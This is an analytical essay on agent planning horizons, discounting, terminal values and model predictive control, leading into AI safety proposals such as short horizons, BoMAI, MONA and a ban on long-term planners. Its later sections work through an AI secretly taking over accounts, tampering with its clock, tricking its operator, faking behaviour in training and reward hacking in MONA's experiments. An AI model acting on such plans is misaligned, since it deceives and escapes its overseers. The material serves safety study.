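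According to *AutoVend* (2026), benchmarks that put a model in charge of a shop mainly measure accumulated profit or a similar result, and final results alone give little information about why an agent succeeded or failed. Two agents could both finish with $5,000, one with a full storeroom and the other with bare shelves. If only the cash counts, the second agent hasn't made a mistake, but its behaviour would matter in a real shop that had to open the next morning.

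A researcher could detect an end effect by comparing the last month's orders from agents that know the closing date with orders from agents that don't. A fall in orders alone would not be enough evidence, because performance in these simulations can decline for other reasons.

### Money now or money later

Researchers can also ask a model directly how it weighs the future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, for example, the model gives money at that delay half the weight of money now.

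In *Utility Engineering*, the weight GPT-4o gave to delayed rewards closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which often fits people's choices too. An exponential curve fitted poorly. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as the models got larger. The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the shape of the curve, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep. With κ = 0.2 per month, a reward five years away has a weight of about 8%. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per month gives the same reward a weight of 55%, and the hyperbolic discounter becomes the more patient one only at delays beyond about 37 years. The researchers also left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis, so the trend describes only models whose choices were consistent enough to fit a curve.

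The design doesn't test time consistency either. One option was always immediate, so the model never chose between two future dates and then chose again when the earlier date arrived. People can also prefer early money because they can invest it or because prices rise. A model that gives the same answer may be repeating this financial reasoning and have no pure time preference.

Models may also be imitating what they have read about people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces what appears to be a model's explanation of its own choices. The model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the 20 cents when the earlier sum fell to 16. It described this as a common human pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. At the discount rate these choices imply, the model would value a dollar due in a year at between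 2 and 6 cents today. An assistant that advises people on pensions and degrees seems unlikely to discount the future that steeply when it plans.

Answers can also shift with the model's simulated mood. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered reasoning models a smaller sum today or a larger sum of about $25, $55 or $85 later. When steered towards sadness, several models no longer consistently chose to wait more often when waiting paid better. An agent with a fixed discount factor would not change in this way.

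*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that forced choices have the advantage of separating a preference about time from effort, attention and planning. For the same reason, they can't show how far ahead a model plans on its own. A model could choose to wait five years for a larger sum and still abandon a coding task because its context window was half full.

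## What the agent should value at its end date

In 2008, Yudkowsky criticized would-be AI builders who couldn't make their mathematics work over infinite time and so planned to cut off the AI's horizon after a thousand years. He objected that such an AI would be willing to blow up the galaxy as long as the explosion came in year 1,001 or later. A commenter who linked to Freeman's paper as his own proposal replied that people alive in year 1,000 won't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so an AI that tries to leave the world in a state people want will prevent the explosion.

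The two writers have different agents in mind. Yudkowsky's AI adds up what happens before the date and ignores the rest. The AI in the reply also cares what condition the world is in on the date itself, and a galaxy with a lit fuse is in bad condition. For the reply to work, five things have to be true:

1. The AI scores the world at the end date by how well it matches what people then want.
2. Those people care about what happens after the date.
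3. Their wishes are about what will really happen, and not only about what they expect.
4. The AI can predict the explosion, so its forecasts run past its own horizon.
5. The people's objection outweighs whatever the AI gains by lighting the fuse.

Freeman wanted a finite horizon partly to limit how much the AI has to compute, and forecasting past the horizon adds to that computation. The gain can also outweigh the objection even if everyone hates the idea. Suppose the AI adds up yearly scores on Freeman's scale of 0 to 1,023, and lighting the fuse makes life 2 points better every year for 999 years. If people mind only in the last year, when their score drops from 1,000 to 0, the AI gains 1,998 and loses 1,000, so it lights the fuse. Freeman's rule that losses count about ten times as much as gains would stop it here, but not if life got 11 points better every year.

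### Wishes that leave the future exposed

Suppose nobody in year 1,000 knows about the fuse. An AI that measures how satisfied people are will find them content and leave it burning, while one that compares the world with what people want will put it out, because they want to go on living. Freeman's design separately estimates what people believe and what they want, so it could take the second, better approach. But it learns what people want from their behaviour, and nobody acts to avoid a danger they haven't heard of, so the AI would have to generalise from how people treat familiar dangers.

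Beliefs about what comes after the end date are another problem. In a passage that Peter quotes, Freeman admits that the AI's choices are hard to predict when they involve Heaven and Hell. Someone who expects paradise to follow the end of the world might welcome the explosion, and the AI would have to decide whether that person wants an explosion or only paradise.

People may also know about the danger but not look far enough ahead to care. If people in year 1,000 care only about the next 80 years, an explosion in year 1,081 doesn't bother them. Their concern reaches further if they care about their children's wishes as well as their children's comfort. Suppose each generation gives its own life a weight of 1 and the next generation's satisfaction a weight of 0.5. That satisfaction includes half of the following generation's, so the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. A generation ten steps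 away still counts for about 0.1%. This is geometric discounting, with a discount factor set by the people rather than the designer.

The AI also has a thousand years to influence what people want. An AI that only has to match the world to people's wishes will persuade them that the future doesn't matter if that is easier than putting out the fuse. The designer could use the wishes of people alive today instead, but people in year 1,000 would have to live by the standards of ancestors some forty generations back. Another option is to use the wishes people would have had if the AI had left them alone. Nobody can observe those wishes, so the AI would have to estimate them, and it would have an incentive to bias the estimate.

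If nobody is alive in year 1,000, there are no wishes to satisfy. An AI that adds up people's scores gives an empty galaxy a zero, whether or not the galaxy is about to explode. Earlier generations might object to dying out, but only if they care that far ahead. Freeman mentions that designers could configure his AI to care about beings other than humans, but this would help only if some of those beings were still alive.

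Freeman warned in April 2008 that things might get weird near the end, because people would by then have a longer horizon than the AI. He expected that "the important long term planning is happening in the AI's model of the humans". He thought the AI would still behave reasonably, but he wasn't sure and suggested looking for counterexamples. Wells that will run dry in year 1,040 might be one. If people judge a well by how much water comes out today, an AI that relies on their judgement will approve of the wells too, even though it could easily have predicted the drought.

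### A price on what is left

The reply to Yudkowsky is one case of a more general remedy, which is to give the agent a *terminal value*. At step *k*, an agent with an end date at step *m* then maximizes

*r*ₖ + *r*ₖ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ + *V*(*s*),

where each *r* is a reward, *s* is the state of the world just after step *m*, and *V*(*s*) is the value that the designer gives to that state.

Suppose *V*(*s*) is exactly the most reward that can still be earned from state *s*, with no end date. The agent's actions before the end date *m* can affect later rewards only through the state they leave behind. The best total over all time is therefore the largest possible sum of the rewards up to *m* and the value *V* of the resulting state. The agent maximizes this same sum, so the end date no longer distorts its choices. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*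 (2026) points out that this works for a horizon of any length, even a single step. But the description of the state has to include everything that affects later rewards, such as debts and lit fuses.

An exact *V* can also bring back the problem the end date solved. In Hutter's example, where stopping at step *k* earns (*k* − 1)/*k*, an end date at step 10 makes the agent stop there and collect 0.9. An agent that hasn't stopped by then can still earn as close to 1 as it likes by waiting longer, so an exact *V* values that state at 1. The agent therefore doesn't stop at step 10, and it ends up with nothing. To make the agent collect the reward, the designer has to deliberately choose an inaccurate *V* that values waiting at less than 0.9.

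Finding an exact *V* usually means solving the whole problem with no end date, so designers have to approximate it. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) describes an investment problem that shows the effect of an approximation error. An investor who puts *x* into a company gets back 5*x*^0.34 after one period, reinvests some of it and consumes the rest. Each period's reward is the logarithm of consumption.

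Let the terminal value be *b* × ln *x*, where *x* is the investment left at the end. In the last period, an investor with income *y* reinvests *u* to maximize ln(*y* − *u*) + *b* ln *u*, and the best *u* is *y* × *b*/(1 + *b*). One period earlier, the investor faces the same problem with *b* replaced by 0.34 × (1 + *b*). *b* stays the same when it equals 0.34/0.66, or about 0.515, so using this *b* gives the exact terminal value, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The table shows the share of income that the investor reinvests.

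| Periods left after this one | No terminal value (*b* = 0) | Exact (*b* = 0.515) | Too high (*b* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 34% | 67% |
| 2 | 31% | 34% | 51% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | 41% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% | 37% |

With no terminal value, the investor consumes everything in the last period. If *b* is too high, the investor consumes too little and leaves a large sum unspent. In both cases the error in *b* shrinks by about two thirds with each step back from the end, so it hardly affects the early periods.

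An agent can do much more damage if *V* measures the wrong thing. Suppose an AI runs a town's water supply until year 20 and earns 10 for each year's deliveries. To stop it from draining the reservoir at the end, the designer adds a terminal value of 1 for every unit of water left. After the last delivery, the reservoir holds 50 units. The AI can pump in 40 units of seawater at a cost of 10, which raises its remaining reward from 50 to 80 but leaves the town with a full reservoir of undrinkable water.

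A *V* that is accurate on average doesn't prevent this. If it is right about 99 possible end states and badly overrates one, its average error is small, but an agent that looks for the highest total will choose the overrated state.

### Plans that the controller never finishes

Engineers avoid much of the distortion by having the machine replan before it reaches the end of its plan. In *receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control, a controller measures the machine's state, works out the best plan for a fixed number of steps, carries out only the first step, and then repeats the process. It therefore never carries out the last steps of a plan, where the distortion is worst.

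The last steps of a plan can still affect what the controller does now. In another of Grüne's examples, an error doubles at every step unless the controller pushes back. Each push incurs a penalty equal to its square, and the error must never exceed 2. With no terminal value, every plan lets the error grow to 2 by the end, because a smaller final error has no value in the plan. The controller never reaches the end of a plan, but it always leaves part of the correction for later. Solving the example with a five-step horizon gives an error that settles at about 0.19, where holding it steady incurs a penalty of about 0.035 at every step. Holding it at zero would incur no penalty. With a ten-step horizon, the error settles at about 0.006.

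If every plan has to end with the error at zero, the machine settles at zero even with a three-step horizon. Engineers call such a requirement a *terminal constraint*. More generally, they require each plan to end in a set of safe states, where some action always keeps the machine inside the set. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that this guarantees *recursive feasibility*, meaning that a controller that can find a workable plan now can always find one later. At the next step, it can follow the rest of its old plan and add one action that keeps the machine in the safe set.

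Engineers usually minimize costs, so their version of a terminal value is a *terminal cost*. To guarantee good performance, every state in the safe set needs an action that keeps the machine in the set and lowers the terminal cost by at least the step's cost minus the cost of a step at the best steady state. Under Grüne's other assumptions, the controller's long-run average cost is then the lowest possible, whatever the horizon length. Without terminal conditions, the average cost only comes close to that minimum, and the gap shrinks as the horizon gets longer. These guarantees assume that the controller's model of the machine is correct.

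*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) notes that a terminal constraint generally leaves fewer starting states from which the controller works, and that a terminal cost makes it much harder to estimate how far the controller falls short of the best possible performance. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026), Perez, Sanchez and colleagues use neither. Their controller plans an extra stretch beyond the horizon and weights the cost of that stretch heavily. Increasing the weight lets them prove that more starting states are safe.

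A program can also learn the terminal cost. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) compared a controller with a learned terminal cost to a controller with none, using the same horizon and disturbances. The learned cost reduced squared tracking error by 77% to 86% across five runs. Because the comparison was with a controller that gave the end state no value, it doesn't show how close the learned cost came to the exact one.

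AI planners use the same method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes TD-MPC2, which simulates many short sequences of actions and scores each by its rewards plus a learned estimate of the final state's value. An earlier planner, PETS, has no such estimate, so it has to simulate longer sequences to account for distant rewards, and the errors in its model of the world build up. *MODIP* (2026) scores a plan of *H* steps by its discounted rewards plus γᴴ times the value of the last state. If γ is 0.95 and *H* is 5, that last term represents about 77% of the total weight, so a planner that simulates only five steps can still account for distant rewards.

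*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* argues that a few steps of lookahead correct much of the error in an imperfect terminal cost. This holds in the investment problem, where the error shrinks by two thirds at each step. But discounting alone shrinks an error slowly. At γ = 0.95, an error in *V* ten steps away still has 60% of its weight. Lookahead also helps only an agent whose horizon keeps moving. The horizon of the AI that runs the reservoir is fixed at year 20, and nothing corrects its *V* when it gets there.

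A terminal constraint could answer Yudkowsky's objection without assigning a value to the galaxy. The designer would require every plan to end in a state from which some course of action keeps the galaxy intact indefinitely. A plan that leaves behind an unstoppable process that will destroy the galaxy breaks this rule, whatever people in year 1,000 know or want. However, the AI needs some way to check the rule, and the rule protects only what the designer includes in it. If the rule is too strict, the AI may find no plan that satisfies it.

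### How long the distortion lasts

In many problems, the best plan spends most of its time close to one steady state and leaves it only near the start and the end. Economists discovered this *turnpike property* while studying how economies build up capital. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named it in 1958 after the American word for a toll highway. On a long enough trip, it is faster to drive to the highway and stay on it until near the destination, even if this adds a few miles at each end.

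Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a precise version for linear systems with quadratic costs. If the plan lasts for a time *T*, its distance from the steady state at time *t* is at most

*C* × (e^(−ν*t*) + e^(−ν(*T* − *t*))),

where ν doesn't depend on *T* or on where the plan starts and finishes, and *C* depends only on how far those two points are from the steady state. The first term fades as the plan gets going, and the second is tiny until the end is near. For a long plan, it is therefore nearly optimal to go straight to the steady state, stay there, and leave just in time to reach the required end point.

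Grüne's investor behaves like this too. The steady investment is about 2.23, and without a terminal value the plan departs from it only in the last few periods, whether it lasts ten periods or a thousand. A later end date postpones the bad ending without shortening it, just as the orchard owner stops planting eight years before the end, whenever that is. The turnpike also helps explain why short plans work in receding-horizon control. A ten-step plan and a thousand-step plan both head for the same steady state, so their first steps are almost identical.

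A plan leaves the steady state at the end when its terminal value overvalues or undervalues what remains. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) illustrates this with a fishery. The best steady fish density is 2.75, at which an extra unit of fish is worth about 1.27 by the paper's formula. With no terminal value, leftover fish are worth nothing, so the plan ends with fishing at the maximum rate. In a variant with different costs, a terminal term rewards leftover fish at about 3.6 times their worth on the steady path, so the plan departs from the best steady state to leave more fish.

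This suggests that a designer may need only one number, the value of one more unit at the steady state. For Grüne's investor, it is about 0.23 per unit of investment. An investor already at the steady state who values leftover investment at this rate reinvests 2.23 in the last period, exactly as before. But the rate is wrong away from the steady state. With an income of 10.9 in the last period, the investor would reinvest about 6.6, compared with 3.7 under the exact terminal value.

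The turnpike property limits how long the distortion lasts, but not how much harm it does. An agent could stay on the best path for 999 years and, in the last one, set off a disaster that strikes after its end date. The property fails if the agent can gain without limit by leaving the best path. In Grüne's example of the doubling error, if the error no longer has to stay within 2, the best plan is never to push at all. An agent with unlimited credit would likewise start borrowing at once if the debt fell due after its end date.

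Staying on the turnpike also doesn't mean that people do well in the meantime. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow's turnpike is the path on which capital grows fastest, even if nobody wants that mix of capital for its own sake. Freeman's AI, which saves everything until its last year, follows such a path.

### An end date that nobody knows

A designer could also remove the known last year by stopping the agent's rewards at a random time. If the chance *q* that they stop is the same after every step, a reward *d* steps away arrives with probability (1 − *q*)ᵈ, so the agent behaves like a geometric discounter with γ = 1 − *q*. An agent that has run for fifty years faces the same odds as one that has just started, so it never reaches a year that it knows is its last and in which it would have reason to use up its resources.

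The chance of ending has to stay the same each year. If the end is equally likely to come after any of the next twenty years, the chance that it comes in a given year, if it hasn't already, rises from 5% after year 1 to 10% after year 11 and 50% after year 19. In year 20 the end is certain, so the agent behaves as it would with a fixed end date. With these odds, the weights fall in a straight line. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022) finds that such weights weaken the turnpike property. The number of steps away from the best path can grow with the length of the plan, though more slowly than the number of steps near it.

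An agent that doesn't know its yearly chance of ending will learn about it by surviving. If it starts out thinking 1% and 20% are equally likely, it estimates a 10.5% chance of ending this year. After ten years it is fairly sure the lower figure is right, and its estimate has fallen to about 3%, so it has become much more patient. It is still time consistent, because surviving divides the chances of reaching all later years by the same number.

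The agent must also have no influence over the lottery. With a reward of 1 every year and a 5% chance of ending each year, its expected total reward is 20. Halving that chance would double the total to 40, so the agent would give up almost half of each year's reward to halve it. An agent with γ = 0.95 written into its weights has no such incentive, even though the two agents behave identically when neither can affect when it ends.

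A random end date works well with a terminal value. If the AI that runs the reservoir knows its end date, it can wait until after the last delivery to pump in seawater. If it instead has a 5% chance of ending each year, it can expect 19 more years of deliveries, worth 190, and pumping in seawater would lose them all for a gain of 30. The reservoir has to be in good order every year because any year could be the last. For the same reason, an AI that has to satisfy people's wishes at the end can't save its persuasion for one known day.

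An AI with a 0.1% chance of ending each year runs for a thousand years on average. An explosion in year 1,001 has about 37% of the weight of one today, so Yudkowsky's AI would work hard to prevent it. An explosion in year 10,000 has about one 22,000th of the weight. But a discount of 0.1% a year is far too small to stop Freeman's AI from saving for ever in an economy that grows by 20% a year. To make that AI spend its money, the chance of ending would have to be about one in six each year, which would reduce the weight of an explosion a century away to roughly one 80-millionth.

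## Short horizons as a safety measure

A terminal value makes an agent act as though it cared about what happens after its end date. Some AI safety researchers want to do the opposite and keep an AI's horizon short on purpose. Their argument has four steps:

1. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI may try to get money, computing power or freedom from human control, whatever it ultimately wants.
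2. Gaining power, or deceiving the people in charge, costs the AI something at first.
3. The payoff comes later.
4. An AI that gives the later payoff no weight sees only the cost, so it has no reason to start.

Suppose an AI runs a company's servers and earns a reward of 1 for every step of honest work. It could instead spend ten steps secretly taking control of the company's accounts, with no reward, and then give itself a reward of 3 at every later step. With a moving horizon of *H* = 50, the takeover is worth 40 × 3 = 120 and honest work is worth 50, so the AI takes over. With *H* = 5, the takeover is worth 0 and honest work is worth 5. The takeover is worth more than honest work only if *H* is more than 15. If there is an even chance that someone catches the AI at step 10 and switches it off, *H* has to be more than 30.

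A discount factor has the same effect. If there is no risk of getting caught, the agent prefers the takeover when 3γ¹⁰ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.896. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an AI deciding whether to confront humans. The threshold depends on how likely people are to shut the AI down and how much the AI would lose in a confrontation.

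*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the first step of the argument, on the grounds that power can be useful to an AI that isn't willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Most people would also find more power useful, but their scruples limit what they will do for it. A short horizon is a precaution in case an AI lacks such scruples.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a safety rule will probably conflict with an AI's main goal, which gives the AI a reason to look for loopholes. By contrast, an AI with a short enough planning horizon has nothing to gain from a loophole that would help it only later. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, from limited goals, such as having fun tonight. Vast resources help much more with open-ended goals.

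However, a short horizon may not prevent harm that happens quickly. If the AI could take over the accounts in two steps instead of ten, the takeover would be worth 9 even with *H* = 5, while honest work would still be worth 5. Software can also take thousands of actions in the time a person needs to read one message, so a horizon of an hour may leave plenty of time for a takeover.

### An oracle with a deadline

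*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post, applies the idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's utility drops to zero at a set time and stays there. If this deadline falls after the oracle has worked out how to deceive people but before the deception would pay off, the oracle can't benefit from deceiving them. The post suggests that it might then reveal the plan in exchange for immediate reward, and that such an oracle could even monitor other AIs.

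But the oracle has no stake in whether its warnings are true. If people reward it for revealing plots, it can make one up, as long as they won't find out before the deadline.

The oracle also needs a clock it can't tamper with. If its utility depends on what the clock shows, stopping the clock gives it more time. An AI with five steps left gains nothing from a ten-step takeover, but if it can first freeze the clock for fifty steps, the takeover becomes worthwhile. The post proposes special hardware that measures time by a physical process such as radioactive decay. This helps only if the oracle can't reach the hardware or change the signal on its way to the program.

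After the deadline, the oracle assigns zero value to every action, so it has no reason to avoid harmful ones. People therefore have to switch it off or give it a new deadline.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that combines a short horizon with physical isolation. The design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximize its reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, and every remaining step earns zero reward.

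BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode ends. By then BoMAI has received all the reward it is designed to maximize, so power outside the room is useless to it. If the operator leaves early, the episode ends and BoMAI loses the remaining reward. For example, if it earns 0.5 per step in a hundred-step episode, persuading the operator to open the door after step 30 loses it 35. Confining the operator guards against quick harm better than a short horizon alone, because even a plan that takes one second can't affect the outside world until the door opens.

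The design has a subtle gap. BoMAI learns by comparing possible models of the world with what it observes. Its reward could be the number the operator types in one model and the number stored in the computer's memory in another. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But under the second model, BoMAI could trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that eventually changes the stored number. An event after the episode would then seem to raise the reward for that episode.

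Cohen and colleagues respond by penalizing models that need a lot of memory during an episode. BoMAI multiplies a model's initial credence by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each cell of memory the model needs. With β = 0.5, needing 20 extra cells cuts a model's initial credence to about a millionth of what it would otherwise be. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that treats the world as frozen until the door opens. If this assumption is right, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

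The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues offer a proof of concept from a public leaderboard of learning tasks, where, among the better-performing programs, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, early on, BoMAI will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

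BoMAI can still be useful. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions, and BoMAI requests these episodes more often when it expects to learn more from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the share of episodes the mentor controls falls toward zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But no real computer could run the design, because BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world many times.

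Even a working BoMAI would have a reason to be convincing rather than correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again. In the next episode, for instance, the operator could ask for the best argument against the last answer. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. The operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room.

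But people will want to use BoMAI's answers. If the operator asks for a cancer drug, BoMAI might propose one that looks excellent but causes heart failure ten years later. BoMAI has no reason to prefer a safer drug unless the operator can tell the difference before the episode ends. Millions of patients may have taken the drug by the time doctors notice the problem.

### Approval in place of foresight

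Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind that keeps the AI's own horizon short and has people look ahead for it. The method targets *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the discounted rewards that follow it, so the AI can learn to do something now that makes cheating possible later. MONA gives each action credit only for

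*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval of an overseer who judges how useful the action will be later.

In MONA, approval acts as a terminal value one step ahead, standing in for all later reward. If approval equals the most reward that can still follow, MONA finds the best long-term plan, as any agent with an exact terminal value does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward a human expert would go on to earn, the AI does at least as well as the expert. They also prove that the AI has no incentive to influence anything after the current step. It still has an incentive to win approval now, for example by misleading the overseer.

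In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a small reward if the tests were correct and a larger one if the program passed, but nobody checked whether the tests were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate tests the agent never saw.

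In the second experiment, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that relied on finances alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

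The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, even though a monitoring program found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its reward. These results held across five runs of each method.

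The third experiment tested horizons of different lengths. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to push in even one box. Some horizons were still long enough for the agent to do this but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

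That safe range of planning horizons was wider when the AI needed more boxes to block the camera. A designer who doesn't know how the AI might cheat can't tell where the range ends.

### What approval can't fix

MONA's effectiveness depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the copy's decision. Basing approval on outcomes had restored the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out.

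An AI rewarded only for immediate approval can still develop long-term aims. Suppose a manager approves new features for an app based on how many users they are likely to attract over the next year. The AI can win approval by predicting those numbers and choosing features to match, so it learns to act on consequences a year away. The manager's understanding still limits what the AI can gain, because a plan the manager can't follow earns no extra approval. But this limit works only if the AI aims for approval. If it instead aims to gain users, it may do so in ways the manager would reject.

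MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. The programming agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to spot than long schemes, if each step is small enough to check.

The drawback of this safety measure is that the AI can't learn good plans that people don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems, because people could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring. They meant it for much more capable AI, whose cheating people might not notice.

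### Short training and long goals

An AI trained on short episodes may still end up with long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes the incentive for long schemes, and that a model with a strong "character" might pursue them anyway. Language models learn by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

Long-term goals could arise in several ways. A model that learns to imitate people may imitate someone with a ten-year plan. A goal with no deadline may be simpler to learn than the same goal with one, since the model doesn't have to represent the deadline. Developers can also select for long-term goals by accident. If they train twenty versions of a sales agent on daily sales but keep the version that sold most over three months, they favour agents that give up a sale today to win a loyal customer.

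Training an AI on the reward from each episode should weed out a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal lowers its reward during training. An AI with such a goal may behave perfectly in every episode to keep training from changing the goal, then pursue it after release. BoMAI avoids this problem because its program searches for the actions that yield the most reward in the current episode. The AI systems that people can build in practice learn their goals, so nobody can determine their horizons by reading the code. Even an AI that does have a short moving horizon may rewrite its own program, if it can, so that the horizon stops moving.

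### When a longer horizon makes an agent behave better

Hall argues for long horizons instead, because he expects cheating to hurt the cheater eventually. An agent doesn't need to foresee exactly how each lie would be exposed, because it can mostly rely on a general rule such as "honesty is the best policy". He also thinks that AIs that try to lengthen their horizons will keep this trait as they evolve, because it helps them understand the world.

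Suppose the AI that runs the servers can cheat a supplier. Cheating gains it 6 now but loses it 1 at every later step, because the supplier stops offering discounts. The table shows how much the AI gains or loses compared with honest work.

| Plan | *H* = 5 | *H* = 10 | *H* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat the supplier | +2 | −3 | −43 |
| Take over the accounts | −5 | −10 | +70 |

The AI cheats the supplier with the shortest horizon and takes over the accounts with the longest. It does neither if its horizon is between 8 and 14 steps. As in the camera experiment, the designer could find that range only by knowing how long every harmful plan takes, and in some cases no such range may exist. If the takeover needed only two steps, the AI would benefit from it at any horizon longer than three steps.

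Hall's argument also relies on others being able to punish cheaters. Even when they can, cooperation can break down near a known last round. A sufficiently powerful AI might have nothing to fear from suppliers or anyone else. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what would restrain an AI that doesn't care about people and is far stronger than they are. He draws on the economics of dictatorship, in which a ruler who expects to stay in power takes only part of what people produce, because people who lose everything produce less the next year.

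For example, suppose people produce 100 units a year as long as the AI takes no more than 40, but produce nothing from then on if it takes everything. An AI that considers only the next one or two years takes all 100. An AI that considers three or more years leaves people enough to keep producing, since taking 40 a year for three years brings it 120. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape by moving to a rival AI's territory.

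A short horizon makes an AI less likely to seize power but more destructive if it already has power. Thompson's reassurance about patient AIs applies only to AIs that need what people produce, since an AI with its own mines and factories would lose nothing by taking all that people have.

Other proposals try to make rebellion unattractive without shortening the horizon. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs to prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion. For the AI with *H* = 50 and an even chance of getting caught, takeover is worth 60 on average and honest work is worth 50. If the AI instead values each total at its square root, takeover averages about 5.5 and honest work is worth about 7.1, so the AI stays honest and can still plan fifty steps ahead. But it would take over if it were certain to succeed.

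*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down, but making shutdown so hard to achieve that only an AI more capable than expected could manage it. Such an AI would shut itself down instead of resisting. The paper warns that the AI might first make major changes to the world to ensure its shutdown plan works. If shutdown is its only goal, it has no reason to care what state it leaves the world in.

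### A ban on long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. It argues that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that safety tests are unlikely to reveal this because an agent that plans far enough ahead can behave well during a test to get released. The proposal also includes mandatory reporting, so that governments can find out who can build these agents.

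No major government appears to have adopted the ban by October 2026. *Position* (2025) says existing rules often use the amount of computation as a proxy for how much harm an AI could do, and proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. Action sequences are closer than computation to what Cohen, Kolt and colleagues worry about, but the length of a task doesn't show how far ahead an agent looks, since an agent can begin a ten-year plan with a single message.

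A regulator enforcing the ban would have trouble finding out an agent's horizon. A simple learning program has a discount factor that the regulator can read, but a language model has no such number for its goals. The regulator would have to infer the horizon from the model's behaviour, a kind of test that Cohen, Kolt and colleagues don't trust. A rule about training, such as a maximum episode length, would be easier to check, but developers could comply with it and still produce an AI with long-term goals.

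## Should each person have a separate horizon?

A designer or regulator who limits how far ahead an AI looks usually picks one number for the whole agent. An AI that serves many people could instead take a separate horizon from each of them. A *per-person horizon* is a horizon or discount factor that the AI applies only to one person's interests, so the AI might look five years ahead for one person and fifty for another.

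Suppose an AI manages a small town's public money, and three of the residents are Ana, Bill and Carol. Ana never thinks about life past 75. Bill has no family and cares only about the rest of his own life. Carol is as healthy as Bill, but she wants her grandchildren to do well, and the youngest could still be alive in eighty years.

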